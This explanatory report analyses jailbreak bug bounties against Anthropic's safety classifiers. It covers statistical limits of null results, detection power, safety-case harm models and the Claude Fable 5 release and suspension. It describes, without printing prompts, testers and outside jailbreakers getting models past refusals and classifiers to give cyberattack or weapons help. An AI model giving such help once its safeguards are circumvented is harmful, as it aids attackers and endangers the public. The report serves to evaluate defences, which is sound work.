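Anthropic compared the designs by high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 for the last-generation design to 0.005 for the production one. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production design and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, describes this design as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered".

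The trend is encouraging, but the null result for the production design is weaker evidence than it looks. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours, which is consistent with a rate as high as one per 580 hours. This limit is looser than the 2024 prototype's only because testers spent less time on the production design.

Counting queries instead of hours gives a similar result. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the last-generation design. If the production design were no better, they would find 1.1 on average in its 198,000 queries, and they would have a 32% chance of finding none, as they did. The count of high-risk jailbreaks is a little more informative. At the last-generation rate, testers would find 3.7 on average and have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

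The two-stage design provides stronger evidence against relying on null results. The bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries. At the last-generation rate, it should have found 3.3, and the chance of finding none was about 4%. Many researchers would call that a statistically significant improvement, although the calculation ignores the uncertainty in a rate based on four finds. Yet Anthropic discloses in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The design may well have been harder to break than its predecessor, but the bounty still missed the kind of flaw it was looking for.

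### What the upper limit assumes

The rule of three treats every hour as a fresh, independent attempt. In practice many testers know the same tricks, so the hundredth person to try one adds very little. Kaur uses a standard correction for attempts that come in similar groups:

effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If we treat each active tester's 26 hours in 2024 as a group and set ρ to 0.1 for illustration, the 4,720 hours count as only about 1,350, and the upper limit rises from one find per 1,600 hours to one per 450.

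Kaur counts attempts more strictly when testers learn as they go. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has made one attempt. By that count, Anthropic's 2024 bounty consisted of 183 attempts, and the upper limit on each tester's chance of success is 1.6%. At that limit, about 16 of 1,000 equally capable people would succeed. If the question is whether a second bounty of the same kind would find something, there has been only one attempt, and the original equation with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95%.

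The hourly version also assumes that testers find flaws at a constant rate, so that 100 people working for one hour are as likely to succeed as one person working for 100 hours. The rate probably isn't constant, because testers first have to learn how the safeguards react. The universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, and the four against the last-generation design took 27 hours on average. Testers of the 2024 prototype spent an average of 26 hours each, so if it had a flaw that took one person 100 hours to find, most of them may have stopped long before they reached it. The rate can also rise after the bounty ends, when someone invents a new technique.

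Finally, the limit applies only to the system that people attacked, and a developer may change a prototype substantially before releasing it. Even Anthropic's bounties are hard to compare with one another. Before testing the two-stage and production designs, the company replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring sheets, and offered a larger share of the reward money for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find, or at least more attractive to look for. That counts in favour of the two later designs, but the size of the effect is unknown.

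### Detection power

The chance that a serious flaw remains depends on how likely you thought one was before the test and on the programme's detection power, meaning the chance that it would find a serious flaw if one existed. You can't calculate it from an upper limit on a rate alone.

Imagine 100 systems, of which 50 have a serious flaw. A bounty with 60% detection power exposes 30 of these. The other 20 get a null result, as do the 50 sound systems. Of the 70 systems with a null result, 20 are flawed, which is 29%. If the detection power is 90%, only five flawed systems escape, and they make up 9% of the 55 null results. In general, if q is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the detection power,

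chance that a flaw remains = q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

The starting figure of 50% seems reasonable, given that testers have found universal jailbreaks in four of the six systems described above. The other two, the 2024 prototype and the production design, may contain undiscovered flaws. The table shows the chance that a flaw remains after a null result, for this and other starting figures.

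| Detection power | Starting from 50% | Starting from two-thirds | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 88% |
| 60% | 29% | 44% | 78% |
| 90% | 9% | 17% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 8% |

If a bug bounty has only a 20% chance of detecting a flaw that exists, finding nothing should barely change anyone's mind, whereas at 99% it should reassure almost everybody. The announcement "no universal jailbreak found" could describe either case, so its value depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which the public does not know. A developer could estimate that rate by running the programme on a model with a known flaw, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

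The chance of catching a flaw also depends on how hard it is to find. If the chance of finding a given flaw is the same in every hour of testing, 3,000 hours gives a 95% chance of catching a flaw that takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, but only a 26% chance of catching one that takes an average of 10,000 hours. A programme that reliably catches easy jailbreaks can therefore still be poor at catching the harder ones that remain once the easy ones are gone.

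### Testing until nobody finds anything

Developers usually repair what testers find and then test again, and under Schechter's scheme they continue until the reports stop. But with enough rounds, a period without reports will eventually occur by luck, even if flaws remain.

Suppose the repairs do not help at all, because each closes one route and leaves plenty of others. Testers find two jailbreaks per period on average. The chance that a given period is quiet is

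e⁻² = 13.5%

Over ten periods, the chance that at least one is quiet is

1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰ = 77%

A developer that repeats a bounty until a period passes with no findings, and reports only that period, will probably get a null result even if the system is no safer than when it started. The report, including the number of hours, would be accurate, but readers would need to know about the earlier periods to see how little the last one meant.

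Suppose you initially thought there was a 50% chance that the repairs were useless, and that a quiet period was certain if they worked. Useless repairs would also produce a quiet period 77% of the time, so seeing one should lower the chance that they were useless only to 43%.

Longer quiet periods are much better evidence. If the developer splits the same total time into five periods, each twice as long, the chance that at least one is quiet by luck falls from 77% to 9%. Publishing the count for every period would also help. Counts of 9, 5, 2 and 0 suggest the repairs are working, while 2, 3, 1 and 0 could easily be chance.

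Repairs usually make a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the most frequent flaws first, so later repairs remove rarer flaws and improve the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

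A repair can also introduce a new flaw. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to be confident that it had not was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. By this standard, a developer that adjusts its classifiers a week before a bounty ends can count only that last week as evidence about the final version, unless it has another reason to think the change did no harm.

### The defenders' reply

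People who value null results can accept this arithmetic because they don't claim that a bounty proves a system safe. Anthropic doesn't claim this either. When it announced its first classifiers, it warned that they "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" and recommended using other defences alongside them. In 2026 it wrote that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. Dijkstra's objection applies to testing any complicated machine, but people still prefer to fly in tested aircraft.

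A loose upper limit on the rate of finds still rules out a great deal. If testers needed 300 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in the 2024 prototype, the chance of 3,000 hours without one would be about 1 in 22,000. Before classifiers, attackers needed far less time because ready-made universal jailbreaks were circulating online. The limit of one find per 1,000 hours also supports a higher estimate of the cost of breaking the system than the reward does. At $100 an hour, 1,000 hours of work costs $100,000, compared with a top reward of $15,000. These conclusions depend on the assumptions behind the rule of three, as do the sceptics' calculations.

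Kaur also rejects the idea that safety tests are nearly worthless. A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure when the harm would be common in an unsafe system. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to half as many. After 520 prompts, a clean result is about 1.4 times as informative as a single harmful answer. For much rarer harms, a failure is the stronger evidence, and a clean result on a test of that size is almost no evidence of safety. A skilled tester who adapts to the system can do much better than a fixed list of prompts, if the tester usually succeeds against unsafe systems and usually fails against safe ones.

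Sceptics can reply that the comparison with aircraft weakens the developers' case. Airlines do not put a new aircraft into service because of test flights alone, and passengers are not trying to make it crash. A released model also faces far more attackers than a bounty can recruit. Anthropic's week-long contest drew 13,960 users, including those who never passed a question, and together they spent more than 10,000 hours on it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 3,000 hours without a failure has only a 23% chance of running for another 10,000 without one.

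How much this matters depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Kaur shows how to turn that judgment into a standard of evidence. Suppose a developer starts from even odds that its system has a serious flaw, and thinks releasing a flawed system would be ten times as bad as delaying a sound one. It should then release after a null result only if the bounty's detection power was at least 90%. If a mistaken release would be 100 times as bad, as someone worried about biological weapons might well think, the detection power has to be at least 99%.

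## The intermediate view: a tool for repair and one piece of a safety argument

Few developers could show that a bounty has a detection power of 90% or 99%, but many people who run or study bounties still think they are worthwhile. They care more about claimed rewards than unclaimed ones, because each successful report gives the developer a flaw to fix. They also think the result has some bearing on whether to release a model, but only as part of a larger argument about who might misuse the model and how much harm those people could do.

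### Flaws to fix

Anthropic said its 2024 programme was for "identifying and mitigating universal jailbreak attacks". Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, also see bounties mainly as maintenance. They thought the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards effective after deployment, much as reporting flaws makes ordinary software more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also warned that a developer may mishandle the reports if it has not prepared properly.

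Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment on how much such reports help. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming and split them in half by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half then fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

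The later attacks were not in the classifier's training data, so it had learned more than a list of known prompts. But, as in the retest after the 2024 bounty, nobody had attacked the new version directly. The repair also raised wrongful refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Some researchers object when developers present this kind of testing as sufficient. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature. They found red teaming valuable, but thought that offering it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise calls red teaming "only a small part of a more complete set of tools".

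### The argument around the bounty

The larger argument is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. A developer with a weak model can argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm in question, in which case jailbreaks hardly matter. Once the model is capable of causing that harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and evidence about jailbreaks becomes important.

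The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer might build the second kind of argument. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, and then lists the safeguards it plans to use. Next it gathers evidence that they work, preferably with outside help, and the institute names bounty platforms as one way to get it. The developer also plans how it will reassess the safeguards after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

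*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for a hypothetical developer. The developer argues that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year. The paper considers someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts list the requests that such a person would probably make to the model.

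A red team then tries to get those requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. It combines these curves and extends them beyond the period of the test. Testers keep their accounts because constant bans would interrupt the search. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on a separate team's estimate of how long it takes to get a new account.

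The next step converts time into harm. For a given number of attempts a year, a, and an expected damage per success, D,

expected harm = a × D × average chance of success

The average covers novices with different amounts of patience. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model gets through Q requests a week. With safeguards, the same r requests also cost E(r) weeks of evasion, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

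The novice needs longer to reach the same chance of success as before, and may give up first. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect with no model from the harm it expects with the protected model, then compares the difference with its threshold.

### A worked example

In this invented example, ten novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Six give up after 4 weeks, three after 12 and one after 30, for a total of 90 weeks of work. Each week of work raises a novice's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without AI and by 0.2 points with an unprotected model. The developer will not release a model that adds more than 100 expected deaths a year.

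Suppose the safeguards cost each novice eight weeks. The six with only four weeks to spend carry on without AI, for 24 weeks of work between them. The three with 12 weeks have four left to use the model, and the one with 30 has 22, which makes 34 weeks with AI. The expected number of deaths is

(24 × 0.0002 + 34 × 0.002) × 1,000 ≈ 73

| Situation | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
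| No AI model | 18 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 180 | 162 |
| Safeguards cost two weeks | 140 | 122 |
| Safeguards cost eight weeks | 73 | 55 |

The developer can release the model if getting past the safeguards takes an attacker eight weeks, but not if it takes two. The threshold is a little over three weeks, so a bounty changes the decision if it moves the estimate from one side of that threshold to the other.

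Deriving that estimate from a bounty is difficult, as Anthropic's public contest of February 2025 shows. Anthropic reported that the four participants who answered all eight questions took an average of 50 hours each. If a novice were equally quick and worked 40 hours a week, the safeguards would delay them by just over a week, and the model in the example would add about 137 deaths. But the 339 participants who got past the first question spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, or 925 hours for each person who finished. If a novice needed 925 hours, the safeguards would delay them by 23 weeks, and the model would add about eight deaths.

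Neither figure is right by itself, because the first leaves out everyone who failed and the second counts 339 separate efforts as if one person had made them in sequence. Clymer and colleagues keep a curve for each tester, so their estimate includes the few who get through in a week and the many who never do. A developer running a bounty could collect the same data by recording how long each participant worked and which questions they got the model to answer. Others can't make the calculation if the developer publishes only the number of successful reports.

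### Which steps need other evidence

Even with perfect records, a bounty measures only how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts have to judge how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do. Tests of the unprotected model show how much it would help attackers. The developer also needs a reason to think that its list of questions resembles what an attacker would ask, and that paid testers are at least as capable as the novices they stand in for.

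Clymer and colleagues try to secure the last point by hiring testers with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success and excluding anyone with a conflicting interest, such as shares in the company. The testers should also have all the resources and information a novice would have. The developer should not train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine repairs it will also make after release, because the safeguards may otherwise become good at stopping only those testers.

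The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also describes using a standing bounty after release as one source of a continuous signal of risk. In the safety case, the developer also watches the internet and black markets, and may buy a jailbreak there if a novice could afford it. When the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

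The month is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass the threshold because the simulated novices need a long time to carry out an attack. The researchers call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The argument is also much weaker if somebody could do serious damage with a few answers, since a repair would come too late.

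### How Anthropic used its May 2025 bounty

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out.

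The policy required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it and listed seven criteria. Anthropic cited its bounty under four of them: layered defences, red teaming, monitoring and coverage of other companies' platforms. It also cited other evidence, including expert advice on likely attackers and a system for vetting trusted users.

The bounty, together with other red teaming, revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Most of them produced much poorer answers than an unprotected model would give, though this varied. Anthropic stated that it had "effective remediations available" for all of them, which does not necessarily mean that it had applied and tested them. The redacted public version of its safeguards report omits the exact number of jailbreaks and the change Anthropic made in response to each.

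Anthropic scheduled the bounty to run until 18 May, four days before the release. That left little time after the programme to repair weaknesses or use the results in a safety argument. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust a classifier in one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to correct. However, testers may have reported the important jailbreaks early.

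Anthropic had some evidence that the new classifiers were better. When it replayed attacks that had produced passing answers in an earlier bounty, the 2024 system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. However, the classifiers for release were smaller than those that testers had attacked at scale, and Anthropic wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust than the earlier results implied.

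Anthropic also tested how much a jailbreak helped novices, which no bounty can measure. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

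If that result held generally, a successful bounty report would be less alarming than it looks. But a study with groups of eight could miss a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak degrades the model's answers as much as this one did.

Unlike the hypothetical developer, Anthropic did not calculate expected harm, because it thought nobody could yet reliably quantify the risk. It interpreted its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon. It did forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The decision to release Opus 4 therefore relied on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, often poor in quality and quick to repair, rather than on there being none.

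### Bounties in company policy and law

The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Opus 4 gives "monitoring responses to jailbreak bounties" as an example of how to check that a released system stays within the accepted risk. Anthropic committed to investigating within 30 days if it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, such as evidence that universal jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty paid. A later Anthropic risk report lists the bounty among the protections for ASL-3 models, alongside classifiers, monitoring and access controls. This fits the view of a bounty as part of the defences as well as a test of them.

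The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* summarises it as covering risk assessment, safety frameworks, security measures and incident reporting for models that pose systemic risk. A bounty result would fit most naturally into the risk assessment.

### The November 2026 pause

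Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He wrote that the company would wait until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

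That sentence is the reason he gave. The passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, contains no test results, no number of jailbreaks and no definition of the standard. It also doesn't mention a bounty, so we can't tell from his explanation whether one contributed. The six weeks that Johnson attributes to the pause belong to a separate decision to postpone training the next model, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

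The pause is still good evidence that weak safeguards can stop a release. It was costly, and Amodei said it pushed back some model launches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing and audits. Under such a law, a developer might have to show its evidence for pausing a release or going ahead with it.

### Can a bounty result change the decision?

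A risk of treating a bounty as one input among several is that the other inputs can always outweigh it. If testers find nothing, the developer can cite that as evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find, and if they find something, it can argue that the model's answers were poor and that it knows how to fix the flaw. Anthropic made both kinds of argument in May 2025, the first about its 2024 programme and the second about the new one. Both may have been correct, but Anthropic had not announced what number or severity of jailbreaks would delay Opus 4, so outsiders cannot tell whether any plausible result would have delayed it.

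A numerical safety case does not automatically solve this. If experts in the worked example expected five attempts a year instead of ten, the model would add only 81 deaths even without safeguards. That is below the limit of 100, so the developer could release it whatever the testers found. If the experts expected 20 attempts, safeguards that delay an attacker by eight weeks would no longer be enough, because the model would add about 110 deaths. Nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of two, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

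Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection, aimed at proposals to let a company deploy a model only if outside auditors accept its safety case. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue. In his view, companies would then carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

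The objection is strongest when the developer chooses its assumptions after seeing the result. If it sets them beforehand, it can work out which results would block the release, as with the three-week cutoff in the example, and check whether the bounty could plausibly produce one. If the model would pass under every likely outcome, the bounty may still be worth running for the repairs, but the developer should not cite it as a reason for release.

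A company can also change its own rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argues that Anthropic may have abandoned one of the earliest promises in its scaling policy when it released Claude Opus 4. A later correction to the essay notes that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, although its list of policy versions did not highlight it. A developer could revise a bounty threshold in the same way unless someone outside the company could hold the developer to it.

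## Claude Fable 5: what the bounty reported and what happened after release

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because the US government had imposed export controls after learning of a jailbreak. Part of Anthropic's evidence for releasing the model was a bounty in which nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the bounty's testers were trying to get the model to complete whole cyberattacks, while the report that alarmed the government was about the model finding flaws in code.

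### Why this release depended on safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes in their joint system card as the strongest at hacking it had evaluated. In one test, the model had to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. With its safeguards off, it produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, who use it to defend important software under Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, to everyone else.

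The cybersecurity safeguards follow the two-stage design of Anthropic's production classifiers. The first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. If the system blocks a request, most interfaces send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded from this that Fable 5 was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. In a test of undisguised attacks on a browser engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns.

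That conclusion fails if an attacker can get past the classifiers, so Anthropic called robustness testing "essential to validating that Fable 5 is safe enough" to release. It expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though not to be perfect. Its launch post described them as "now robust enough for a general release", but stricter than Anthropic would have liked.

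### What the bounty tested

Anthropic ran the bounty with Gray Swan. Participants had to get the model to carry out offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier Opus models could usually complete, so that if the model failed, this would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that it lacked the skill. Participants could use other software, including other AI models, provided the tested model did the key intellectual work. A jailbreak counted as task-specific if it got the model to complete one task, and as universal if it unblocked most or all of them.

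In the bounty's public competition, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. By 5 June, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thought corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attempts produced task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks that also have defensive uses. Only participants in the private competition attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

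ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes a simpler statement from Anthropic's launch announcement, that the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The word "over" turns a rough estimate into a minimum, and readers would probably assume that testers had spent those hours on Fable 5.

The difference matters because the private competition was so small. At the public competition's pace of about 36 seconds an attempt, 2,000 attempts would take only 20 hours. Participants may have made many attempts before each submission, and Anthropic gives no hours for this part. But suppose a submission is equivalent to one public attempt, and Fable 5 was exactly as easy to break as the modified Opus 4.8. The expected number of task-specific jailbreaks would be

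2,000 × (2 ÷ 100,000) = 0.04

and the chance of finding none would be about 96%. If each submission stood for ten attempts, the chance would still be 67%. By the rule of three, 2,000 failures are compatible with a success rate 75 times as high as the public competition's. The private result therefore adds very little to the public one, and the case for Fable 5 rests on how closely its safeguards resemble those on Opus 4.8.

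Anthropic disclosed most of these limits itself. It noted that the two sets of safeguards were not identical, and that its checks on private participants and the short programme had limited the number of attempts. Participants also could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no access to the API, which lets software send requests to a model. They could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Customers did get API access at launch. Outside researchers then tested Fable 5 with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, and *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that it resisted most of them but was weakest against attacks that adapted to its responses.

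The system card's account of the bounty doesn't give the size of the rewards, so readers cannot use Schechter's method to put a lower bound on the cost to break. It reports that Anthropic continued the private competition as hourly paid work because the task was hard and the company wanted to keep participants engaged. The change suggests that the safeguards were strong, but also that testers might have been losing interest in a prize they did not expect to win.

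### What other testers found before release

Anthropic also reported several tests outside the bounty, some of which got further.

| Tester | System attacked | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5, final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
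| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five on another technique | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed no tasks, but found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
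| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | Completed 5% of tasks |

The AI Security Institute's result is the most worrying, because its testers attacked the safeguards Anthropic was about to release and quickly made progress. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but they were still modifying their jailbreak to do so when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute cautioned that the time its testers took did not measure how robust the safeguards were. The testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks in which the model uses tools.

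The unnamed partner's result looks much better, but the partner tried jailbreaks that were already public, whereas the institute's testers developed their own. The safeguards seem to have stopped familiar attacks well but new ones less well.

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 with default safeguards and 5% on Fable 5. Unlike the bounty participants, it could go back after a block. However, Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teaming. If those attacks resembled the ones in this test, the 5% figure may overstate how well the safeguards would resist outside attackers.

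None of the testers reported a universal jailbreak, but they found several ways to get the model to give some forbidden help. Anthropic published these findings with the release. Outsiders then found more ways, which should not have surprised anyone who had read the system card.

### The first public claims

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, according to Anthropic, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information from public sources. The first group may have come from Opus 4.8 after a request was blocked, though Anthropic did not say so.

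Anthropic also argued that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it had refused, and had not defeated the separate classifiers. This is partly a disagreement about the word "jailbreak". Refusal training is a safeguard too, so getting round it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But it doesn't show that anyone could get the help with cyberattacks or weapons that the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained such help, though outsiders can't repeat that review.

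Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated more bluntly that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". A commenter replied that most users could not repeat what Pliny had done, because it took many tricks and unusual experience. That is a fair argument about how hard the restriction is to bypass, unless somebody publishes a version of the jailbreak that anyone can copy.

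0DIN, a company that runs a bounty for flaws in AI systems, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 on the first day of its release. A week later, it reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 11 had worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall expected the count for Fable 5 to rise, since the suspension had cut the testing short.

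These numbers support Anthropic's claim that its safeguards had improved. They are weaker evidence about danger, because Hall does not report what the 11 jailbreaks unblocked or how useful the answers were. 0DIN also sells testing services, so it gains when customers think existing jailbreaks are a problem. Its result and the unnamed partner's zero can both be true, since 0DIN has a different collection of jailbreaks and may have counted answers on subjects other than hacking.

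### Amazon's report and the export controls

Most accounts trace the government's intervention to Amazon, though Hall blamed Pliny's jailbreak. Amazon researchers had tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and reported a jailbreak to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they asked him to tell the Treasury secretary. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. It is unclear whether the White House had requested the tests, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

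The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

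The order and the suspension are well documented, but the administration and Anthropic disagree about the hours before them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. In the calls that followed, according to the same source, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple, worked on other models and did not show a flaw in the safeguards. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and said "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix it or pause access.

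The jailbreak was probably not the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had widened access to the earlier Mythos Preview, and the company was already in a legal fight with the government over military use of its models. The government's response is therefore a poor measure of how severe the jailbreak was.

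Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) again cited the testing, this time "thousands of hours in total" by the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff, which had found no universal jailbreak. This total covers far more than the bounty and includes people attacking different systems with different goals. Anthropic objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over "a narrow potential jailbreak", and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

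### How serious was Amazon's finding?

Amazon's report is not public, so most people have to rely on descriptions of it. The most detailed independent description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bounties. Anthropic sent her the report for an opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

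In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. They got the model to repair the code and then, after several manual steps, to help produce scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work that every capable model must be able to do, and thought Anthropic could not prevent it without making the model worse for defenders.

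Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw, which makes the finding sound more serious. This may be the code that Moussouris called a test script, since defenders often have to trigger the original flaw to test a repair. Attackers can also use such code.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. These results are strong evidence that this particular output gave attackers nothing new, but they come from the company with the most to gain from that finding.

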